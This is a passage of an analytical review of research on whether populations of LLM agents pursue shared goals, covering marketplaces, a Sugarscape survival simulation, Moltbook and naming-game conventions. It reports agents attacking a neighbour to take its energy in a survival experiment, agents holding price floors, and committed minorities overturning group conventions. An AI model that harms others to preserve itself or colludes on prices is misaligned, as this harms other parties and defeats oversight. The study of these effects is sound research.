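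Sol's price of $2.14 fits individual profit-seeking better than a shared aim of keeping a $2.15 floor, though the three sellers' emails alone might suggest that aim. The broken agreement doesn't rule out a common aim, since human cartels also have cheats and the other members may still be loyal. The others' response matters most. If they match $2.14, they are protecting their own sales, but if they keep to $2.15 and share the cost of bringing Sol back, the floor begins to look like something the group is pursuing.

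### Buyers who take the first offer

Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace to study how well agents serve the people they represent. They told each customer's agent to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price. A customer who values a meal at $22 and pays $10 gains $12. If the restaurant lacks the live music the customer asked for, the meal is valued at $0 and the customer loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses across all customers.

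When the software showed each agent the three businesses that best matched its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents came close to the highest possible total customer welfare. Agents can do this without a common aim, because total welfare is the sum of individual gains, and an agent that does well for its own customer raises the total without trying to.

The failures fit a group aim even less well. Agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, so a fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than a better offer did. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by about 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A single planner maximising total welfare would compare offers, but these agents mostly took the first acceptable one. Bansal and colleagues also kept the market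 static, so no agent learned from earlier purchases. Customers therefore had no chance to notice a bad restaurant and steer later customers away from it, a correction that might have revealed a common aim.

### Survival without instructions

Agents in these markets and in *Theory of Scene* are told what to maximise. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave their agents no goal. They modelled their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. In their version, agents use energy whether they move or stand still, and regain it from food. They can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt lists these options and includes the rule that an agent without energy dies, but it contains no instruction to survive.

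Masumori and Ikegami's agents foraged, reproduced and shared food when it was plentiful. The researchers suggest that the models picked up the aim of surviving from human writing. The prompt also makes it obvious that survival is at stake. Either way, that aim did not arise from interaction, because agents that were alone in their worlds also looked for food.

Some of the group's behaviour looks more collective. In a world with two rich patches of food, Masumori and Ikegami measured how far the agents in each region moved in the same direction:

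φ = |*v*₁ + … + *v*ₙ| / *n*

φ is the length of the average move in a region, where each agent's move is an arrow of length 1, or zero if the agent stays put. If everyone goes north, φ is 1, and if their moves cancel out, it is 0. For agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, φ exceeded 0.8 early on, then fell once they had plenty of energy. Masumori and Ikegami interpret the alignment as the formation of distinct social groups with their own norms. But neighbours who see the same food will also walk the same way, which could explain why the alignment faded when the agents no longer needed food. Rerunning the simulation without messages would show whether the agents were following one another or the food.

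In a harsher experiment, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83 per cent of trials, and both Gemini models attacked in half. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and gave energy away in 83 per cent. These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each model had only six trials. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to the prompt describing the agent as a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent.

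Haiku's gifts are the clearest case in these experiments of agents giving up resources they were unlikely to get back. But individual generosity predicts these gifts as well as a common aim does. If the two agents shared the aim of, for example, keeping at least one of them alive until food appeared, they would agree on a survivor and give it everything. An agent that stays put uses one unit of energy per step, so two agents with 20 units each last about 20 steps, while one agent with all 40 lasts about 40. Two generous agents might instead pass energy back and forth until both died.

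The most explicit talk of a common aim came from an agent in the larger simulation. Masumori and Ikegami's rules mention no colony, but the agent had already written of "colony viability" in its notes, which the software copied into its next prompt. The agent then sent its neighbours a message promising to coordinate food gathering to "optimize colony sustainability". On the same turn it stayed where it was and shared none of its 343 units of energy. Food was plentiful, so the neighbours may not have needed its energy. A shortage would have tested the promise by forcing the agent to choose between its own reserves and the colony.

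## Did agents on Moltbook and Chirper organise themselves?

Researchers wrote every agent's prompt in the fishing and pricing experiments, but thousands of strangers wrote the prompts on Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026. Nobody gave the Moltbook agents a shared task, so any common project would have to come from the agents, their owners or the platform.

### How an agent joins

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers and connect to a language model. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes how OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in editable text files. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality, MEMORY.md holds a compressed history of what it has done, and HEARTBEAT.md contains instructions for each time the scheduler wakes it. The agent can edit these files, so its character may drift from what the owner wrote.

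An agent registers itself after receiving Moltbook's instruction file (the "skill file"), and its owner confirms by email and with a post on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the file and found that the interval between visits changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, which is why descriptions of Moltbook give different figures. The instructions urge agents to "be the friend who shows up".

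A post therefore depends on the owner's past and current instructions, the platform's files, the posts the agent has just read and the model itself. *When Agents Talk* (2026) emphasises the owner's influence most, since the owner decides what the agent believes and which topics it discusses, although some owners probably leave their agents a good deal of freedom.

### A religion, manifestos and a private language

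On 29 January an account posted, "The Church of Molt is open. 63 Prophet seats remain." Its followers called themselves Crustafarians, after crustaceans, which grow by shedding their shells. The Common Reader's essay *Moltbook* quotes what appears to be their creed, which includes "Memory is sacred" and "The heartbeat is prayer". Other accounts posted manifestos that called humanity obsolete, and some seemed to be inventing a language that people could not understand. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity".

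Doubts about Moltbook arose almost as quickly. Huamani (2026) wrote in an Associated Press report, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, that some people appeared to be hijacking the site and posing as AI. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) recounts three investigations from the first days. The security company Wiz found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone and that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents. Reporters at 404 Media showed that the same flaw let outsiders post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

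The Wiz figure works out to 88 agents per person, but most of those agents probably never posted, since Garcia found only about 185,000 active ones by October. *MoltGraph* (2026) links 2,328 agents to the X account of Moltbook's founder, who created them for maintenance and testing, and no more than four to any other X account.

Some posts that sounded political were spam. Ning Li found 118 copies of one message that declared AI agents united and called for "No more humans". It opened with "Karma for Karma", an offer to trade votes.

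### Reading the clock

These discoveries show that people could have written the famous posts, not that they did. Ning Li tried to settle the matter from the timing of posts. An agent that acts only when its scheduler wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner can tell it to post at any moment. Li measured the unevenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

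Suppose two accounts each post five times in 16 hours. The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so its CoV is 0.18. The second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours, with the same mean but a standard deviation of about 4.6, so its CoV is 1.16. Li's method would class the first account as autonomous because its CoV is below 0.5, and the second as human-influenced because its CoV is above 1.

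Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 accounts, up to 10 February. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts that the method requires. Of these, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li then searched for the first post on each of six topics that had drawn attention and compared how common each topic was before and after a security shutdown that began on 31 January.

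| Topic | Timing of the first account | Fall in share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
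| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li could classify the first account for only four of the six topics, and none of those four was clearly autonomous. This is weak evidence that autonomous accounts don't start topics, because if 15.3 per cent of accounts look autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about half the time (0.847⁴ = 0.51).

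The falls after the restart are no better evidence of human authors. Li reasons that a topic which shrank when owners had to log their agents in again must have depended on the owners. But talk of "my human" shrank more than Crustafarianism did, and Li attributes that talk to the skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A topic could also have shrunk because the joke had grown stale or because other kinds of posts had multiplied.

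Li's evidence about comments is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments (32.4 per cent) that Li had collected by 5 February, nearly all of them on that day. When two of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between them was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, although their comments varied more than other accounts' did, which may point to several operators. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) covers 1.84 million comments, and two of the same accounts wrote about 18 per cent of them. So some of the clearest coordination on Moltbook came from what looks like a commenting script.

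### What else makes an account irregular?

Ning Li's method assumes that an agent left alone posts regularly. But Moltbook's agents were not supposed to post every time they woke. Suppose an agent wakes on a perfect schedule and posts on a fraction *p* of its visits, at random. Over a long record, its CoV is

CoV = √(1 − *p*)

An agent that posts on one visit in four has a CoV of about 0.87, which is in the ambiguous range. Its CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts on more than three quarters of its visits, so the method is best at recognising agents that use the least judgement about when to post.

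The change of schedule on 5 February also fell within the two weeks Li studied. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten gaps, and then every half hour for 40 gaps, would have a CoV of 1.17, so Li would class it as "human-influenced" even if no human had intervened.

The shutdown could have had an even larger effect. Ten gaps of four hours and one of 44 hours, the length Li gives for the shutdown, produce a CoV of 1.5. Li describes excluding gaps shorter than a second but doesn't mention correcting for the shutdown. This may help explain why only 9.2 per cent of accounts looked autonomous in the window from 30 January to 2 February, which contains most or all of the shutdown, compared with 47.9 and 39.3 per cent in the next two windows. Li instead attributes the jump to scheduled agents resuming before their owners did.

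Zerhoudi and colleagues later tested the 100 busiest accounts still active in early March and found irregular timing in 99 of them, though the accounts were plainly automated. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, far faster than anyone can type. They timed comments as well as posts, so their figures do not replace Li's, but they show that a machine can be as irregular as a person. Lewis also argues that irregular timing does not prove an account is human, although regular timing is evidence of automation.

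In some cases, an agent acts at irregular times because of a human who never changes its words. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook for a week, waking them every 20 minutes. When sessions failed, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. Regular timing can also hide an owner's influence. An owner could write "found a religion" into a personality file once, and the agent would then preach on a regular schedule. Timing can at best detect an owner who is intervening now, so it cannot establish where an agent's aim came from.

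Li checked whether promotional language or the owner's X profile supported the timing evidence. Neither was related to the timing, with both associations at 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li infers that the signals capture different kinds of human influence. That is possible, but it means that nothing in the text confirms who wrote it.

The main remaining validation is the restart, when Moltbook had reset every agent's login and owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, against 36.9 per cent overall, and concludes that human-run agents came back first. But the first agents to return were those with attentive owners, who may or may not have been writing the posts. The conclusion also contradicts Li's own explanation of the windows above, in which the scheduled agents returned first.

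The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. Li puts it between 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, which is 68 hours, not the reported 44. Li, Li and Zhou counted 19,753 active agents on 2 February, when the site was offline by Li's dates. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would fit both that traffic and the 44 hours. In that case, the "first six hours" in Li's comparison began a day after the actual restart.

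Li finished the paper in under three weeks, with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The open database and the traced screenshots are good evidence that people faked or steered some of the famous posts. The timing figures add little to this evidence, and they do not show whether a person or an agent founded the Church of Molt.

### Did the agents change one another?

A group cannot settle on a goal of its own unless its members influence one another. Li and colleagues tested for such influence in 290,251 posts that 38,830 accounts made between the launch and 8 February. They used software that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar lists.

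One test asked whether agents learned from votes. The researchers cut each account's history into blocks of ten posts, and picked out the three best-scoring and the three worst-scoring posts in each block. If votes mattered, the next block should move towards the successful posts and away from the failures:

net progress = increase in distance from the worst posts − increase in distance from the best posts

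A positive number means the agent gave its readers more of what they liked. Across all accounts, the numbers clustered around zero, and shuffling the votes at random gave almost the same distribution.

Another test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another account's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on than if it had commented on a random one. Accounts also changed less the more they posted, and did not drift towards a common subject.

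Li and colleagues then published 45 posts asking agents to name influential accounts or notable posts on the platform, which had tens of thousands of active accounts. Thirty of the posts got no reply, and only one drew references to accounts or posts that existed.

These careful tests make it very unlikely that agents across Moltbook shared a purpose in its first 12 days. But they don't show that the agents couldn't influence one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than half of all posts received no upvotes, so many agents had no approval to learn from. They also found that the checklist had no step for reading replies to one's own posts until about 1 March, three weeks after Li and colleagues' data end. Before then, agents that followed the checklist may never have seen what others thought of their posts.

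Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked several such changes to the instructions. On 8 February, Moltbook capped what new agents could do in their first 24 hours, and their average activity in that period fell from 33 actions to four. The skill file had long encouraged agents to vote for good posts, with little effect. After the checklist also told them to, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, a small rise based on four days of data. The caps are better evidence, because activity fell abruptly and almost entirely in the actions they restricted.

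### Hollow or alive?

Other researchers describe Moltbook as more social. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities, and enforced those norms against outsiders. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) treats Moltbook as a set of communities with topics, feelings and relationships worth studying. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), however, examines whether posting there is social or largely an "as-if performance".

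*Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports apparent governance and religion on Moltbook, but a reciprocity of only 4.1 per cent. Reciprocity is the share of links between accounts that run in both directions, as when A and B comment on each other's posts. Ning Li found 1.09 per cent and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 per cent, against 20 to 60 per cent on most human networks. The differences among the three Moltbook figures matter little, because a link looks one-way whenever the reply is missing from the data, and Li had complete threads for only 11.6 per cent of the comments posted in the period.

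Some apparent disagreements between studies come from counting different things. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6 per cent of threads nobody replied to a comment. In Garcia's data the figure is only 13.2 per cent, but it covers only threads with at least 25 comments, and shorter threads offer less chance for a reply. Even these larger threads grew wider rather than deeper, with a typical maximum depth of three. In both datasets, many agents answer a post and few answer each other.

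Garcia also found similarities with human networks. A few posts attract most of the comments, and a ten-hour-old post receives new comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as on Twitter. A feed that ranks popular posts first and pushes old ones down could produce these patterns even if the agents had no relationships with one another. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to the size of the discussion, but on Moltbook a discussion ten times as large had only about six times the upvotes.

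The studies conflict over rewards and norms. Feng and colleagues report a strong response to rewards, and Li and colleagues report none. Both could be right if votes affected how often agents posted, or in what style, but not what they posted about. The findings on norms are harder to reconcile. Among 863 communities with more than ten posts, Zerhoudi and colleagues found only 12 that kept to a subject. The travel community contained nothing about travel, and the chess community covered "everything except chess". Feng and colleagues' result may still hold, because a community could have a typical tone or format without keeping to its topic. But if the agents enforced norms, they did not enforce the most obvious one, which is staying on topic.

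A busy feed can easily look organised. In one community in *MoltGraph*, comments by three accounts were followed by other agents' comments on the same post in 97 per cent of cases, with average delays of 26 to 146 minutes. *MoltGraph* interprets this as one agent's comment triggering action by others. Agents that return every half hour and comment on whatever is new would produce much the same result, so testing this interpretation requires a comparison with similar posts on which the three accounts never commented.

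### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai, a Twitter-like network for agents, came before Moltbook. A study of about 32,000 of its agents and 7 million posts over one year found both homophily, where similar agents connect with one another, and social influence, where connected agents become more alike. The two are hard to separate because a cluster of like-minded agents looks the same whether its members chose one another or converged. Seeing which came first takes a long record, and Li and colleagues had only 12 days of Moltbook data.

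Memory is an unlikely explanation for the contrast, because Li and colleagues say that Moltbook's agents have memory and Chirper's don't. (Zerhoudi and colleagues dispute this, and treat Moltbook's agents as having no lasting memory between sessions.) The software is a more likely explanation, because agents that keep meeting strangers have little opportunity to become alike. On a Twitter-like network such as Chirper, an agent sees many posts from the agents it follows. Until 25 February, Moltbook instructed its agents to be very selective about whom they followed, and Ning Li found that 86 per cent of first contacts there came from new posts in the feed.

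Even a clear finding that agents influence one another would not show that they pursue a collective goal. The next section covers the closest controlled test of convergence, in which agents settle on a shared name for something.

### The Church of Molt under the four checks

Crustafarianism is the best-known candidate for a collective project on Moltbook.

The religion almost certainly passes the pattern check, because agents without contact would be very unlikely to all invent a Church of Molt. But Ning Li identified the religion by keywords such as "prophet" and "the claw", much as Ahn and colleagues identified converts in Minecraft by the word "spaghetti". Li's keywords appeared in 0.51 per cent of posts before the shutdown. Across Li's six topics, 91 per cent of the relevant material was in new posts rather than replies, so agents proclaimed more than they discussed.

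It is unclear whether an agent wrote the religion's founding post unprompted. Even if one did, much of the religion came from material already available to it. The platform is named for moulting and OpenClaw for a claw, and the creed closely follows the files an agent runs on, with its memory, heartbeat and context (the text the model can see at one time). Lewis found other agents that borrowed from human culture in this way, for example by adapting the chains of transmission in Islamic hadith scholarship into a security procedure for checking new skills. Lewis identified three such agents whose timing rules out a person typing for them, so agents can evidently write like this. But a person who knew OpenClaw could have written the same creed as a joke.

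Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* proposes, in effect, a test of whether the religion predicts anything about believers' behaviour besides their posts. If it forbade tool calls (the use of outside programs) on the Sabbath, would believers stop making them? Even if they did, researchers would still need to compare them with agents whose owners had written the same rule into their files, and check whether believers kept the rule when it put them at a disadvantage. The creed quoted above requires no such change in behaviour, since an OpenClaw agent already keeps a memory file and wakes on a heartbeat, whether or not it considers them sacred.

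After the shutdown, the church's share of posts fell to 0.18 per cent. This is poor evidence on whether its believers would act together to overcome an obstacle, because only owners could reconnect the agents. A better test would be whether the believers who were reconnected sought one another out again or simply commented on whatever now appeared in their feeds. So far, the church shows little more than that a text can spread through a population of agents.

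Cryptocurrency accounts seem to adapt better when their efforts are blocked. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64 per cent of posts in the main community were similarly formatted automated messages for creating tokens. On 14 February Moltbook banned such promotion there in its skill file, and the daily number of cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 per cent. On 25 February it introduced a puzzle that agents had to solve before posting and relaxed its rules on following. The cryptocurrency share of the main community's posts then rose from 15 to 53 per cent. The researchers suspect that the promoters got round the puzzle or exploited the looser rules.

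Li and colleagues cite the token posts as large-scale coordination that arose because agents had an incentive. But the incentive is enough to explain the posts, just as the bottle depot's payments were enough to explain the clean park. When agents keep going despite an obstacle, this counts as the group correcting itself only if they help one another past it.

### Agents that speak for residents

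Researchers studying Moltbook try to remove the effect of owners' influence on their agents. In a Californian experiment in June 2026, that influence was intended, and the agents of 239 residents drafted a charter. If each agent represented its resident faithfully, the charter's aims came from people.

Pettit's court example shows that a group can still reach a conclusion that most of its members reject, and a charter with many connected clauses gives many chances for this. A useful control would be to have each agent write a charter alone, then combine the 239 versions clause by clause. If the charter they wrote together were more consistent than the combined version, and the agents defended a clause that most of them would have dropped when asked separately, there would be some reason to say the group had its own view. Without that comparison, the charter is evidence only that agents can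 draft a document on people's behalf, like a committee of delegates.

### Moltbook after the excitement

The number of agents active each day on Moltbook peaked on 11 February, at 33,790 according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, which contradicts Ning Li's statement that the platform had largely wound down by 6 February. Of the accounts with at least five posts or comments, 92.7 per cent had stopped posting and commenting before the last two days of the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded, which left few members who could carry a project from one week to the next. In March, Reuters reported that Meta was buying Moltbook.

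By early October, the number of agents active each week had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak of about 124,000, and only a few dozen new ones were joining each day. The remaining agents still published about 10,000 posts a day. This smaller, older population is better suited to the checks than the population of the first two weeks, because an observer can pick out its long-standing accounts in advance.

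## Can a population of agents settle on a norm that nobody prompted?

On Moltbook, outside observers can't tell whether a shared phrase arose among the agents or came from their owners. In a laboratory, the experimenter writes every prompt and can leave out any mention of what the group should agree on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, took this approach using the naming game, a model of how a community without a leader settles on one word for a thing. Researchers had already run the game with simple programs and with human volunteers.

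### What an agent sees

A standard population has 24 agents, all running the same language model. The software picks two at random, and each chooses a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Then the software picks another two.

The prompt describes a 100-round "partnership game" between Player 1 and Player 2, in which each player tries to maximise its own points. The agent sees the last five rounds it has played, with both players' choices and payoffs, and picks a letter for Player 1. The prompt doesn't mention a population, or that Player 2 is usually a different agent each time. The agents therefore have a reason to match their current partner but not to seek agreement among all 24. The software also shuffles the list of letters for every agent in every interaction, so the agents can't agree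 simply by picking the first one.

With all four models that Ashery and colleagues tested (three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), the whole population ended up using a single letter, although two agents picking at random from the ten available would match only one time in ten. The agents did not vote on the letter, whereas those in Emergence World voted on their laws. Several letters were about equally popular at first, then one pulled ahead and the rest disappeared. Three of the models took no more than 15 population rounds, in each of which an agent plays once or twice on average, whatever the size of the group. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds, and so did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

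### Three rounds by hand

Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 picks each of two letters, Q and M, depending on what the agent remembers. With an empty memory, it picks M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. It repeats its letter 99 per cent of the time after matching its partner, and switches to its partner's letter 97 per cent of the time after a mismatch.

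Suppose agent 1 opens with Q and agents 2, 3 and 4 open with M. The table shows their choices over three rounds, with the measured probability of each later choice.

| Round | Pair | Choices | Points for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | Q and M | −50 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | M and M | +100 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | M (95%) and M (99%) | +100 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | Q (99.5%) and M (99%) | −50 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | M (100%) and M (85%) | +100 |
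| 3 | 3 and 4 | M (99.9%) and Q (84%) | −50 |

Agent 1 fails to match its partner in the first round, copies the partner's M, and keeps it. Agent 2 also copies its partner after a mismatch, switching from M to Q, but its next partner, agent 4, says M. They fail to match, so agent 2 goes back to M and agent 4, which had matched on M earlier, switches to Q. After three rounds, three of the four agents are saying M, so agent 4 will probably hear M next and switch back.

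No agent knows what the group is doing. Each responds to its most recent partners, and M spreads because an agent that fails is now more likely to have met an M than a Q. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) describes the mechanism as a chain in which one agent's arbitrary choice serves as evidence for the next agent.

### A preference that single agents don't have

If the two letters were equivalent, each should become the norm in about half the runs. Over 40 runs per model, M became the norm in all 40 with both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, in 36 with Llama 2 and in 26 with Claude, although single agents with empty memories showed no detectable preference for either letter. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. The Claude result is the weakest, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8 per cent of the time.

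The bias first appears in the third round. An agent that played M and then Q, and failed both times, picks M next in 85 per cent of cases, like agent 2 above. An agent with the mirror-image history (Q, then M, two failures) picks Q in only 45 per cent of cases, whereas the two figures would be equal if Llama 3.1 treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, the third choice is M 56 per cent of the time. This small advantage then grows, because agents that say M more often match on M more often and go on saying it.

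Sometimes a group settles on a norm that its members already preferred. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the groups always settled on A, which single agents already chose far more often than any other letter. Agents that share a preference need little contact to agree. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, single Llama 2 and Claude agents had no detectable favourite, so a shared preference can't explain why their groups agreed.

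### How group size changes the choice

The same research group next asked how many agents it takes for a collective bias to decide the outcome. Running a language model for every choice in a large population costs too much, so Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, asked four models in advance how likely they were to pick each of two words, for every memory an agent could have. A remembered round can have gone four ways, so an agent that remembers up to five rounds has

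1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

possible memories. Simulated agents then draw their choices from this table of probabilities, and their behaviour closely matches that of agents that call the model each time.

Flint and colleagues used eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", and ran groups of 24 agents 1,000 times for each pair and model. Interaction often strengthened single agents' existing preferences. Sometimes it created a preference where they had none, as when GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" came to favour "African". It could also reverse a preference. Single Llama 3.1 agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Individual preferences were also not enough to predict which word a group would favour. Single agents of all four models had nearly the same tendency when choosing between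 "her" and "his", yet Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups favoured "his".

The collective preference grows with the size of the group. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", the share of agreeing groups that chose "African" rose as follows:

| Agents | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

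In a group of three, one or two lucky choices at the start can settle the matter. In a group of a thousand, the luck averages out and a slight tilt in the members' responses decides. Flint and colleagues express this with an equation for a population so large that chance no longer matters. If *x*ₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, then

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

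The first term counts agents that leave state *k* when they play another round. The second counts arrivals, where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. The equation contains no randomness, so the same starting conditions always lead to the same outcome. The population size at which real runs became this predictable ranged from two agents (Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall") to about 10,000 (QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White"). For two word pairs, large Llama populations failed to agree.

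The "misalignment" in the title means a departure from the members' preferences and does not directly concern human values. A "preference" here is only the choice an agent makes with an empty memory. In Pettit's court, the group reaches a verdict that two judges still reject, while in the naming game every agent ends up choosing the winning word. The table of 1,365 memories already contains the tendencies that lead agents to that word, and a researcher can obtain them by questioning one model alone.

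### Overturning a convention

Once a group has agreed, how hard is it to change the group's mind? Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with successful rounds on one letter, then introduced committed agents that always played the other letter, whatever happened. They did this for both the letter that usually wins (the strong convention, M) and the one that usually loses (the weak one, Q). Ashery and colleagues give the number of committed agents needed to convert everyone else:

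| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 groups that started in full agreement on Q abandoned it without any committed agents present. The rows aren't strictly comparable because the Llama 3 agents remembered three rounds instead of five, and their figures come from three runs instead of ten.

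A minority can win because its effect on a few agents can spread to the rest. If five of the 24 agents are committed, an ordinary agent meets one of them in 5/23 of its rounds, or 22 per cent, so on average about one of its five remembered rounds is a failure. With ten committed agents, the average is about two. By chance, some agents will remember three or four failures and start playing the minority's letter. Their partners then remember more failures too, and the change can spread without further help from the minority.

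In these experiments any agent can meet any other, which is rarely true of agents in use. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks. On the most uneven network, where a few agents have many contacts and most have few, the median share of committed agents needed was 3 per cent if they were the best connected, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they were the least connected, with the same members and convention in each case.

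### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents worked out the convention for themselves. Language models learn from text that includes the research on coordination games. An agent that recognises such a game may already know that players who match should stick to their choice, and that everybody ends up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what theory the set-up resembled, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer predicted that the group would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the experiment can't distinguish an agent that discovers a convention from one that follows the literature, because both would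 produce the same results. They think that disguising the letters wouldn't help, because a model could still recognise the game from its structure, and that the experimenter would need a game the model had never encountered.

They also object that the simulation code makes agents discard their other words after a match, which makes repeating the matched word trivial. Flint and colleagues' later work weakens this objection considerably, because their agents remember failed rounds as well as successful ones, forget only the oldest, and still reach agreement as a group.

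*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers the main charge, that the agents were following a script from their training data. The researchers asked eight models, five times each, whether they were playing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. An agent that believes this can't be following a script for bringing a population to agreement. The models advise sticking with the first successful letter, but if agents did that, different pairs would get stuck on different letters. The reply adds that a scripted population would not give way to a committed minority or, as Llama 3.1 did, abandon an established letter unprompted.

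The last of these points and collective bias seem to be the strongest arguments, because a model could not learn from the literature on coordination games that M beats Q. The minority argument is weaker, because an agent that knows the game and wants to match its partner should change its letter once enough partners use another one. Locking in could also come from a different learned rule, which is to repeat a success and copy the partner after a failure. This rule will bring a group to agreement whether or not the agents know that there is a group, and a model could well have picked it up from its training data. Barrie and Törnberg show that models can name the game when asked, but this is not evidence that naming it affects how they play.

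*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) later tested that link by running the naming game with 12 smaller open-weight models. A model's ability to recognise an experiment did not predict any of its behaviour. Ten of the 12 models formed conventions, but in five of them the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. When each agent received its own shuffled list, these five models needed 75 to 129 interactions to meet the test for a convention, up from 50, the fewest at which the test could detect one. They still settled on the same names as before. Much of their agreement therefore came from a shared preference for a particular name, like the letter A in the earlier experiment, and only part of it came from interaction.

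### Why a shared name isn't yet a shared goal

The naming game passes the pattern check more clearly than any earlier case, at least where single agents have no favourite name. Ashery and colleagues measured what agents do without contact, and the difference between one match in ten and nearly ten in ten does not depend on interpretation.

By the source check, the winning letter is emergent because nobody chose it, but the incentive to match comes from the prompt, which offers 100 points for each match. Agents can settle on a norm without that incentive. In *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the prompt mentions no reward, no other agents and no aim of agreeing, only that players repeatedly choose a label for the same thing. Groups of 24 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents still settled on one of three meaningless labels. In groups that mixed two models of the Claude 5 family,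 each starting with its own label, the larger model's label won 81 per cent of the time. Minegishi and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's stronger tendency to repeat whatever label dominates its memory. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that agents outside the laboratory also adopted names and wordings without a reward for matching, roughly in proportion to how often these were in view.

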